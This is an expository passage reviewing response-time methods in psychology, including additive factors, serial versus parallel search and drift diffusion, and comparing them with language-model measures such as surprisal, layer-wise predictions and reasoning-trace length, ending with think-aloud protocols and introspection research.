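Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method (1969) combines two manipulations. Suppose people memorize a list of digits and then judge whether a test digit was on it, and blurring the test digit adds 70 ms to the time they need to identify it. If identifying the digit and comparing it with the list are separate stages, blurring should add 70 ms whatever the length of the list. If blurring also slows each comparison, its effect should grow with the list. Additive effects therefore suggest that the two manipulations affect separate stages, and an interaction suggests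 that they affect a shared one. The method assumes that each stage finishes before the next one starts, and that a slower stage still passes on the same result. In 1979, James McClelland showed that processes that overlap in time can also produce additive effects.

### Serial and parallel search

In the early 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend showed that a parallel search can produce exactly the same response times as a search of one item at a time. Sternberg's straight line therefore doesn't prove that people search in that way.

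Suppose a person has to check three items. In the serial version, she checks them one at a time, and each check takes an exponentially distributed time that averages 100 ms. The chance that a check finishes in the next instant is therefore constant, at a rate of 1/100 per ms, however long it has been running.

In the parallel version, she works on all three items at once, splitting a fixed capacity among them. Each item gets a third and finishes at a rate of 1/300. When one is done, she divides its share among the rest.

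| Waiting for | Serial rate per ms | Parallel rate per ms |
|---|---|---|
| First item to finish | 1/100 | 3 × 1/300 = 1/100 |
| Second item | 1/100 | 2 × 1/200 = 1/100 |
| Third item | 1/100 | 1 × 1/100 = 1/100 |

In the parallel version, the unfinished items have already been running for a while, but this gives them no head start because the times are exponential. In both versions, the total is the sum of three independent waits that average 100 ms each. The probability density of finishing at time t is t²e^(−t/100)/(2 × 100³), with a mean of 300 ms and a standard deviation of 173 ms. More trials would not distinguish the two versions, because their whole distributions are identical. Both also predict that mean time rises in a straight line with the number of items, since each extra item adds 100 ms. A straight line is evidence against a parallel search with unlimited capacity, in which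 every item always runs at the full rate, because three items would then take only 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 183 ms on average.

A different experiment can separate the two versions. Making some items harder doesn't help as long as the person has to finish them all, since the total amount of work is the same in whatever order she does it. But suppose there are two items and she can answer as soon as she finishes either one. The experimenter makes neither, one or both of them twice as much work:

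| Harder items | Serial, random order | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| One | 150 ms | 133 ms |
| Both | 200 ms | 200 ms |

In the serial search, making each item harder adds 50 ms. In the parallel search, making one item harder adds only 33 ms, because the easy item will probably be finished first, and making the second harder too adds another 67 ms. In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed this kind of test into a general method that also compares the full distributions of response times. The method assumes that making one item harder doesn't change how fast the other is processed.

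### Speed, accuracy and the drift-diffusion model

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so a response time is hard to interpret without the error rate. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978, explains both with one process. Evidence starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves at random until it reaches one of them. The drift rate v is its average speed towards the correct answer, and the boundary separation a represents caution. If the noise is 1,

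error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

The error rate depends only on the product of v and a. Two people with the same product will therefore make equally many mistakes, but may take very different amounts of time:

| | Slow and cautious (v = 1, a = 2) | Fast and less cautious (v = 2, a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 s | 0.19 s |
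| Standard deviation | 0.58 s | 0.15 s |

These people would get the same score on an accuracy test, although the second extracts evidence twice as fast. If she were as cautious as the first, with a = 2, she would be right 98% of the time.

Recorded times also include non-decision time, which people spend seeing the question and moving a finger. If this were 0.30 s for the first person and 0.87 s for the second, both would average 1.06 s. The spread of their times would still differ, so researchers usually fit the whole distribution.

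Response times can also help with the recovery problems described in the previous section. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) added drift diffusion to a learning model for the magic-carpet task and fitted it to data from 23 people. The drift rate depended on the difference in value between the two options. In the full version of the original model, which used only choices, just one parameter had a correlation above 0.6 between its true and recovered values. With response times, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for three of the learning parameters. But response times did little to show which of several learning rules people were using, and the model predicted them well only for the second of the two choices in each trial.

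### What could stand in for time in a language model

A language model with 32 layers runs all 32 for every token, whether the question is about the capital of France or an unsolved problem in mathematics. The time per token depends on the computer and the length of the text, but not on the difficulty of the question. A reasoning model can write a longer trace for a harder question, but each token in the trace still takes one pass through the same layers.

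Researchers have therefore compared human response times with other measures from the model. One is surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a word a lower probability. Another is how the model's answer develops from layer to layer. Neither is a duration, so both need a linking hypothesis about how they relate to response times.

### Surprisal and reading times

In a typical study of surprisal, people read a text while a device tracks their eyes, or they press a key to reveal each word. Researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length. They then add a language model's surprisal as a predictor and measure how much the log-likelihood improves.

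Until about 2020, better language models usually predicted people's reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among newer models. They compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on stories read by 181 people and newspaper editorials read by 10. Within each family, every increase in size made the predictions worse.

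The larger models' errors were mainly on nouns and adjectives, including names, which people read more slowly than surprisal predicted. An obscure politician's name may appear often enough in the training data for a model to predict it easily, though most readers couldn't. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) also found that most models of a modern size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on.

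Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models now predict words much better than readers can. They attribute this to the amount of training data, better long-term memory for that data, and better short-term memory for the text at hand. They recommend building models with more humanlike memory.

The evidence on whether humanlike short-term memory helps models predict reading times is mixed. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small models on ten million words, roughly what a child hears in the first few years. In some of the models, the influence of earlier words faded with distance, except within a short stretch of recent text. These models learned language better than those with perfect memory but predicted reading times worse, and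 memorisation of rare words did not explain why. The result doesn't refute Oh and Linzen, because the models were far too small to be superhuman, but it shows that a more humanlike memory doesn't automatically improve the fit to reading times. Thamma and Heilbron also cite a study in which a different bias towards recent words did improve the fit.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that ordinary reading depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They counted word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Reading times correlated best with the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and progressively less well with those of longer sequences. They also tracked the Pythia models through training, using published snapshots. The more closely a snapshot's surprisal followed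 the statistics of word pairs, the more closely it followed the time readers first spent on each word (r = 0.993 in one collection of texts). Surprisal matched both most closely early in training, at around two billion tokens, as in the earlier finding.

Michaelov and Levy have a plausible explanation based on timing. Readers typically spend under 250 ms on a word, and their eyes need over 100 ms to prepare the next movement. Readers therefore decide to leave a word at most about 450 ms after their eyes landed on the previous one, probably before they have fully worked out what the text so far means. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only word pairs, and they note that more powerful models predict some other measures of language processing better.

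A table of word-pair counts has no layers or attention, yet it predicts reading times almost as well as the best snapshots of the neural models. The match between surprisal and reading times is therefore weak evidence that people and transformers share a mechanism. Surprisal theory wasn't designed to identify a mechanism either. It holds that a reader's knowledge of grammar and meaning affects reading time only through the probability of the next word, so two systems that assign the same probabilities by different methods predict the same difficulty.

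Garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation, may show the limits of this idea. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" for the main verb. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) reports that surprisal predicts much too small a slowdown, and suggests that readers slow down to revise the sentence's structure. The problem may lie in the models rather than the theory, since *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) maintains that surprisal from a suitable model can account for the effect.

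### Predictions from inner layers

Researchers normally compute surprisal from a model's last layer. The logit lens treats an earlier layer's activity as if it were the last layer's and converts it into probabilities for the next word. The tuned lens does the same after applying a small correction learned for each layer.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied these methods to 21 models and 15 sets of human data. The data included reading times, the N400 (a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears), and times from the maze task, in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing the more plausible of two words. The table shows how much surprisal, computed from different layers with the logit lens, improved the predictions. The figures are comparable only within a row.

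| Human measure and text | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, newspaper editorials | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Key-press reading, stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, sentences from novels | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |

Early layers generally predicted fast measures better, while late layers were better for slow ones. The last row is an exception, but its order reverses under the tuned lens, which gives 11.3 for the first fifth of layers and 37.1 for the last. When each model's best layer was used, larger models matched or outperformed smaller ones on most of the data.

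A model with 64 layers has more chances than a model with 6 to include a layer that scores well, and Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data on which they scored it. But in the larger models, around 80% of the inner layers typically beat the best last-layer score in the same model family, so the result doesn't depend on a few layers that scored well by chance.

"Human-like internally" is a strong description of this finding. The researchers also found that surprisal from early layers resembles the statistics of word pairs, which Michaelov and Levy found to be good predictors of reading times. The early layers may fit well simply because they have not yet made much use of the wider context. Layer depth is also only a rough proxy for time. A 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi and others found that shallow layers did better on ordinary text and deep layers on sentences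 with difficult grammar, according to the summary in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026). In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), surprisal from two fairly small models predicted reading best at later layers.

### How an answer forms across layers

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) looks for signs of a conflict between two answers. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. The paper uses the logit lens to calculate, at every layer, the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one. If these are −1, −3, 2 and 4 in a four-layer network, Chicago is ahead in the first two layers and Springfield in the last two. "Time to decision" is then 3, the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. "Change of mind" is also 3,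 the wrong answer's largest lead.

One study tested 18 language models on capitals, animal categories, logical arguments and sentences that went against gender stereotypes. When there was a tempting wrong answer, the models generally reached a decision later, and the measured change of mind was larger in the capitals and animals tasks but not in the other two. In the capitals task, the small GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, the very large Llama 3.1 405B favoured the correct city throughout, and the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B switched from the tempting city to the correct one.

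In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues compared such measures with human data. The data included keystrokes they recorded as 56 people typed the names of capitals, and mouse movements from an earlier study in which 108 people chose between two animal categories. Adding a measure of how the model's answer developed across layers often improved predictions of people's accuracy, speed and hesitation over a baseline that already included the model's final confidence and uncertainty. The same was true for two image-recognition models. But many of the individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models were worse at predicting people on the animal task.

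These results suggest that some of the same questions are hard for people and models, in a way that the final probabilities don't fully capture. They don't show that both resolve the conflict in the same way. For capitals, the researchers collected human data only on questions with a tempting wrong answer, so they couldn't check whether people took longer on these than on other questions. In drift diffusion, a person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary, but a network continues to its last layer even if its preference settled long before. Researchers measure the network's time to decision afterwards, and it has no effect on when the network responds.

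Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, applied a similar idea to reading. They measured where in the network a word's surprisal changes most. Suppose two words both start with a surprisal of 10 and end at 2 after four layers:

| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Late word | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.78 |

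Resolution depth is the average position of the changes, weighted by their size, on a scale from 0 (the bottom of the network) to 1 (the top). Under ordinary surprisal, these words are equally difficult. In data on about 82,000 words and ten models, people spent longer on words that the models resolved late, and on the words just after them.

Resolution depth improved the log-likelihood by only 0.26 per thousand words, about 2% of the improvement from surprisal. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the layers, and untrained networks didn't show it. It also varied a lot between texts. For the GPT-2 models it came almost entirely from one set of newspaper articles, and the average across the eight collections was not statistically significant when each was treated as one example of many possible texts. The advantage over shuffled layers was more consistent, appearing in seven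 of the eight collections.

Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations. Late words may take people longer because they require more computation, which would be a real similarity in process. Or the inner layers may simply help estimate how predictable the word was for a human reader, whose expectations differ from the model's final ones. A simpler measure, a word's surprisal averaged over all layers, gives some support to the second explanation. It ignores the order of the layers but captures about half of the gain, and resolution depth adds no statistically significant information beyond it. To decide between the explanations, Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability the same.

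## Length of reasoning as a substitute for response time

A reasoning model can write more before it answers a harder question, so the length of its reasoning trace is the closest thing it has to a response time.

### The cost of thinking

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared trace length with human response times on seven tasks. People and DeepSeek-R1 worked on the same problems:

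- sums written in digits
- sums written in words
- syllogisms
- formal logic problems, such as judging whether statements are consistent
- relational problems, such as working out whether Ann is taller than Cat if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat
- intuitive judgements about short physical and social scenes
- ARC puzzles, where the solver sees how some coloured grids change and has to make the same change to a new one

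Within each task, R1 tended to write longer reasoning traces for problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variance in people's average times. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Both R1 and people spent the least effort on sums and the most on ARC puzzles. Five other open models gave similar results.

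The 0.97 is a correlation across tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.57, which is within tasks. It also comes from only seven points, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to almost 1. A model could get a high correlation across tasks without distinguishing hard problems from easy ones within a task. For example, a model that wrote 100 tokens for every sum and 5,000 for every ARC puzzle would put these tasks in the right order, but the length of its traces wouldn't show which sums are harder than others. The reverse is also possible. If a model wrote three times as much for a hard problem as for an easy one in every task, but more for sums than for ARC puzzles, its trace lengths would match people's response times within tasks but not across them.

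Tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. An ARC puzzle has much more to take in than an arithmetic problem, and people answer it by filling in a grid. If a system just spent longer on bigger problems, its reasoning length would probably still track people's response times across tasks. The correlations within tasks are therefore better evidence that R1 responds to difficulty.

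### Three letters and three replies

In 2026, the journal that had published the study, *PNAS*, printed three critical letters, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems' behaviour can be correlated even if they use different algorithms. The sorting programs are an example. On reversed lists of 3, 6 and 9 numbers, selection sort makes 3, 15 and 36 comparisons, while gnome sort makes 6, 30 and 72. Both counts rise because longer lists need more work by either method, and their correlation is exactly 1. Among lists of the same length, however, only gnome sort's count varies.

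De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared algorithm, but replied that the correlation is still an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the replies defend a similarity at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models both spend more effort where a problem calls for it. Some readers may have taken a stronger claim from *The cost of thinking*, in which MIT News said that reasoning models have a humanlike approach to thinking in at least one important way. MIT News also reported there that the researchers still wanted to know whether models and brains represent information similarly.

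The second letter came from a group that included Jeffrey Bowers, one of Centaur's critics. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the traces that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the traces altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same amount for both, and reasoning models can write long traces even for a sum as simple as 2 + 2.

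Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions. A model could then reproduce the typical length of a solution without needing the extra computation. The accuracy result offers only limited support for this, because reasoning models get almost every sum right and a longer trace has little room to help. But their high accuracy doesn't explain why removing the trace did so little harm. If a model can solve a problem without a trace, the trace's length can't measure how much writing the problem required.

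De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and do grow with several kinds of arithmetical difficulty. They explained the long traces for easy sums as a floor, the minimum that the model writes for any problem. Human response times also have a floor, called non-decision time. A floor would weaken the correlation among easy problems without ruling out a real one among harder problems. Some evidence also suggests that the extra writing matters when problems are hard enough. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that higher effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of a set of everyday reasoning problems.

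Yueqing Hu's letter suggested that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next but doesn't faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to track the effort of human thinking. They have a point. Arthur notes that on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens can replace a written chain of thought, presumably because each one gives the network another pass. The length of such a trace would still measure computation, even though its content would be worthless as a report.

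But length may also depend on a plan the model makes before it starts to write. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* reports evidence that models' internal activity sets the length of their reasoning beforehand, and that changing the size of one component of that activity changes the length. Trace length would then partly reflect a forecast of how hard the problem is, whereas in drift diffusion nothing fixes the response time beforehand. Either a good forecast or an actual search could make trace length correlate with human response times, so the correlation alone can't show which one produced it.

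### Changing the effort setting

Hu followed the letter with a study more favourable to the original finding. Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort on six of the seven tasks. They left out ARC because it may depend more on vision than on verbal reasoning. The correlation between trace length and human time was positive in every task at every setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. It averaged about 0.51 at each level of effort, and the correlation across the six task averages stayed at about 0.89.

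Hu and Wang interpret this stability as a sign that the models learned during training how to distribute effort, and that the setting only puts an upper limit on it. But in many tasks, the setting hardly changed the length of the traces. For sums, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. If the traces barely change, their correlation with human times can't change much either, whatever the reason for it. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that a failed manipulation would make a stable correlation uninformative, but they treat the weak effect of the setting as a finding in its own right.

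The statistical test was also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the setting affects the correlation and that it doesn't. The three comparisons gave values from 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect as if it had one. Researchers conventionally call evidence moderate only when this ratio is at least 3. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

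The effort setting did matter in the four-button task described earlier, where raising it brought gpt-oss-20b's fitted memory much closer to people's. A fairer test of Hu and Wang's hypothesis would use tasks like that one, where the setting strongly affects behaviour.

Their results on arithmetic are more informative. They compared four pairs of easier and harder sums: addition and subtraction, sums without and with carrying, sums with two and three numbers, and sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind, which also took people longer. This includes most of the comparisons between one and two digits, where Vankov and colleagues had found little difference in their 12 sums. But the 48 comparisons consist of 16 repeated at three effort settings, and the traces for sums were nearly the same length at all three.

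Carrying gives the most detailed match. Adding 47 and 38 requires carrying a one, while adding 42 and 36 doesn't. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the numbers were in digits but not when they were in words. Gpt-oss-120b likewise wrote significantly more on carrying problems only when the numbers were in digits. With the two models combined, the effect pointed the same way but was not quite significant (p ≈ 0.08). Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing at length could not produce such a specific pattern. That seems right, although a significant effect in one format and a nonsignificant one in the other don't show that the two effects differ. Carrying might also lengthen a trace simply because a model that writes out column addition needs a few extra words to record the carried digit. It would then share a step with people who add in columns, but that step comes from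 the method taught in school, which appears often in the training data.

### Imitating a longer solution

If Vankov and colleagues are right that models reproduce the lengths of solutions in their training data, a model trained directly on such solutions should show the correlation at least as strongly as one that learned its own way of solving problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this across 14 models. Some were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers. Others were "distilled" models, trained to imitate the reasoning traces of models of the first kind.

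The teachers' trace lengths correlated with human response times at 0.64 on average, and the students' at only 0.34. The students had learned to write long traces, but their traces lengthened less reliably on problems that people find hard. This is evidence that imitation is not the whole explanation, but imitation may explain some of the correlation, since the students kept about half of it. Distilled models are often smaller than their teachers, so size could also contribute to the difference. In Arthur's experiment, though, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b matched human response times better than models more than thirty times its size.

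A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model, one by reinforcement and one by imitation. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, proposes such a comparison and notes that developers of many current models combine both methods. This makes it hard to tell which method produced the correlation in any particular model.

### Making a choice harder on purpose

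Most of these studies use existing problems and judge their difficulty by how long people take. Davidson instead deliberately made some choices harder. In a content moderation task, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, judged the same pairs.

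A person can choose almost at once between a post with a racist slur and one with nothing offensive, but if both contain the same slur, the person has to look for something else, such as the topic or the number of likes. Pairs matched in this way took people 31% longer than other pairs, and they lengthened the models' reasoning traces by between 51% (Gemini) and 306% (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B). Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also mentioned the replies and likes more often for these pairs.

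How well trace length matched human time depended enormously on how Davidson grouped the decisions:

| Grouped by | Groups | Correlation across the six models | Highest correlation the human data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single decisions) | None | 0.15–0.19 | Not estimated |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
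| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Single response times are noisy because people read at different speeds, get distracted or click without thinking. Suppose that the kind of pair accounts for only 4% of the variance in single response times. Even a perfect measure of each kind's difficulty would then correlate with single times at just 0.2. Averaging the times for 1,000 pairs of each kind would remove most of the noise and raise the correlation to 0.99. Davidson's 28 groups contained nearly 1,000 pairs each on average.

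Averaging helps only when it preserves the differences in difficulty. When Davidson randomly assigned pairs to groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Random groups all contain a similar mix of easy and hard pairs, so averaging removes the differences in difficulty along with the noise.

The high figures therefore show that the same kinds of choice are difficult for people and models, but not that the length of a trace is a good guide to how long a particular person will take over a particular pair. The within-task correlations reported by de Varda and colleagues fall between these extremes because they average over people but not over problems. Anyone who compares studies without accounting for this could easily mistake a difference in averaging for a difference between models.

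Davidson's experiment also narrows the possible explanations based on training. The posts were about equally long, and the choices had no correct answer that developers could have rewarded. Still, Davidson accepts that the models may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons. Trace length would then be useful for finding difficult cases, but it wouldn't show that the models resolve them as people do.

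The models also agreed with people less often on difficult pairs. Each model matched the person's choice 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the longest traces, compared with 75% to 95% on the fifth with the shortest. Trace length may therefore reflect how debatable a question is more than how long people need to think about it. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When people judged how likely a conclusion was, trace length correlated at up to 0.50 with their disagreement, but at no more than 0.25 with their response times. In Davidson's content moderation experiment, people also took longer on the more debatable choices, so it can't separate the two explanations.

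### Finding the best explanation

Arthur tested abductive reasoning, which means looking for the best explanation of some evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the better one. The experiment used 160 such problems, and each of the 120 participants answered 40.

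Arthur chose story problems because the form of a syllogism partly reveals its difficulty. A model may simply have learned to associate "Some A are not B" with long solutions. The stories have no such formal markers, although a model might still use other cues, such as how similar the two explanations sound.

Text length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, since longer stories take longer to read. After Arthur controlled for text length, the correlations between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The correlation was highest for gpt-oss-120b, whose trace length explained about 30% of the remaining variance in response times, or 35% of what any predictor could have explained given the noise in the human data.

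Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3 as a non-reasoning baseline. When prompted to think step by step, it reached 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not statistically significant. So at least some of the match may not depend on using a dedicated reasoning model. A larger set of problems would be needed to tell whether R1 matches people better.

Averaging over several runs of a model improved the match with human response times, for much the same reason as averaging over people. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b with some randomness in its choice of tokens, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The many studies that use one trace per problem may therefore underestimate how closely trace length and human time are related.

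People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 83% of the time on problems that R1 got right, and 48% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories and had not memorised the answers. It counts against memorisation, but some of these problems may be ambiguous or have a questionable official answer, which would produce shared errors without a shared way of reasoning.

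### Persisting and giving up

A correlation across problems doesn't show how either system uses its time on one problem. Suppose two people each solve half of a set of equally hard puzzles. One takes three minutes on each puzzle she solves, and gives up on the others after a minute, when she sees no way forward. The other takes one minute on each puzzle he solves, and keeps trying the others for three minutes before he gives up. Both average two minutes per puzzle, but they have opposite policies about when to stop.

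Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for such a difference by reanalysing the data from de Varda and colleagues on three of the tasks. Wang separates "difficulty registration", or whether a system spends longer on harder problems, from "deliberation allocation", or how it distributes further work once it runs into difficulty. On the ARC puzzles, trace length correlated with human time across problems, though only at 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The table converts the estimates into percentages:

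| Task | People's successes, compared with their failures | Models' successes, compared with their failures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational problems | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the ARC puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts, while models wrote more on failed ones. The estimates for intuitive judgements point the same way, but on the relational problems people spent longer and models wrote more when they succeeded. When Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 relational problems they shared, the models' estimate changed direction. Each model had made only five to eight mistakes on this task, so neither estimate for the models is very reliable. The difference between people and models on the ARC puzzles held up in every alternative analysis.

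The human data from the ARC puzzles suggest that some people gave up early, while others worked hard without success. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When Wang controlled for the number of changes, the estimated difference between people's successes and failures fell by about half. Some of the extra time on successful attempts may have gone into building the answer, while the models' trace length counts only tokens written before the answer.

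The data don't show how any one person or model decides when to stop. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. The human records don't identify participants, so the long successful attempts may have come from people who were generally more persistent or careful. Repeated attempts by the same model and records that identify each person would remove this uncertainty.

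Wang suggests that people and models may place a different value on continuing. On this account, a solver should take another step if the expected improvement is greater than the cost:

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ

V is the value of stopping with the best answer available at that point, and κ is the cost of the step. If solving a puzzle is worth £1 to someone and another minute of work would raise her chance of success from 40% to 45%, that work is worth 5p to her. She should stop if spending the minute on something else is worth more. A model has no similar reason to save time unless its training penalised long traces, and it may have learned to prefer them. It might also expect more progress from another step than a person would. Either difference could make a model persist where a person gives up, even if they agree about which puzzles are hard.

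Wang proposes testing whether the extra writing is useful by giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets on the same problem many times. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, writing more is a sensible policy, though it sometimes fails. If accuracy levels off while the traces get longer, much of their length reflects something other than progress towards an answer.

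## Process tracing, spoken thoughts and reasoning traces

The time someone takes to solve a puzzle, or the length of a model's reasoning trace, reveals little about the steps that led to the answer. Psychologists therefore also use process tracing, which means recording what people do as they work towards an answer, such as what they say, where they look and which facts they look up. A language model's reasoning trace looks like the same kind of record, but it may not be one.

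### Thinking aloud

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to say whatever went through their minds as they solved puzzles. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The only solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970, so everyone who solves it gives the same answer, whatever their method.

The spoken record is more informative. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R must be odd. Someone who works through the columns, unlike someone who tries digits at random, will mention T early and will know that R is odd before she knows its value. Newell and Simon wrote programs that solved such puzzles and compared the programs' steps with the transcripts.

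In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers can rely on people to report what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If a thought is already in words, as with the digits in mental arithmetic, saying it aloud takes almost no extra work. An image has to be put into words first, but this shouldn't change how the person solves the problem either. Asking people for reasons can change how they do the task, because they may have to work out something they would not otherwise have thought about. Their explanations may also be guesses.

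The best reports are therefore about a specific problem, and people give them during the task or straight after it. People who are asked "How did you do these tasks?" after fifty trials are likely to give a theory of what they did instead of a memory of it. Even good reports have gaps. People can't describe how they recognise something at a glance, they leave out steps that practice has made automatic, and they tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a protocol reliable "only for what it positively contains, but not for that which it omits".

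They treated a spoken report as behaviour that a process model has to explain, like a response time, and wanted researchers to check it against other behaviour rather than simply believe it. In one experiment that seemed to discredit spoken reports, people sorted cards into two piles and stated their rule each time. They chose the right pile on 71.8% of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48.4%. But someone who knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the rest would also choose the right pile 71.8% of the time. In a later version, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

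### What people leave out

The best-known evidence against the reliability of people's accounts of their own thinking comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

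In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide") from about 10% to 20%. The students usually explained their answer by something other than the word pairs, such as their mother using Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would. Their evidence included an experiment in which people read a scene from a novel about a baby drowning. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of readers who had seen the description said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. If people give the same account whether or not they had the experience,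 the account probably doesn't come from the experience.

Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of these studies, participants answered questions after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. In many, participants also had to report things they couldn't have remembered, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another condition. Similarly, the position effect is a pattern across 52 shoppers who each made one choice. A shopper may have inspected the last pair more closely, liked how it felt and truthfully said so, without knowing why she liked it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have misidentified what the shoppers were supposed to introspect about. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

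Both sides could accept that people can report what they are thinking fairly well but are much worse at reporting what caused those thoughts. This matters for language models because most tests of reasoning traces are about causes.

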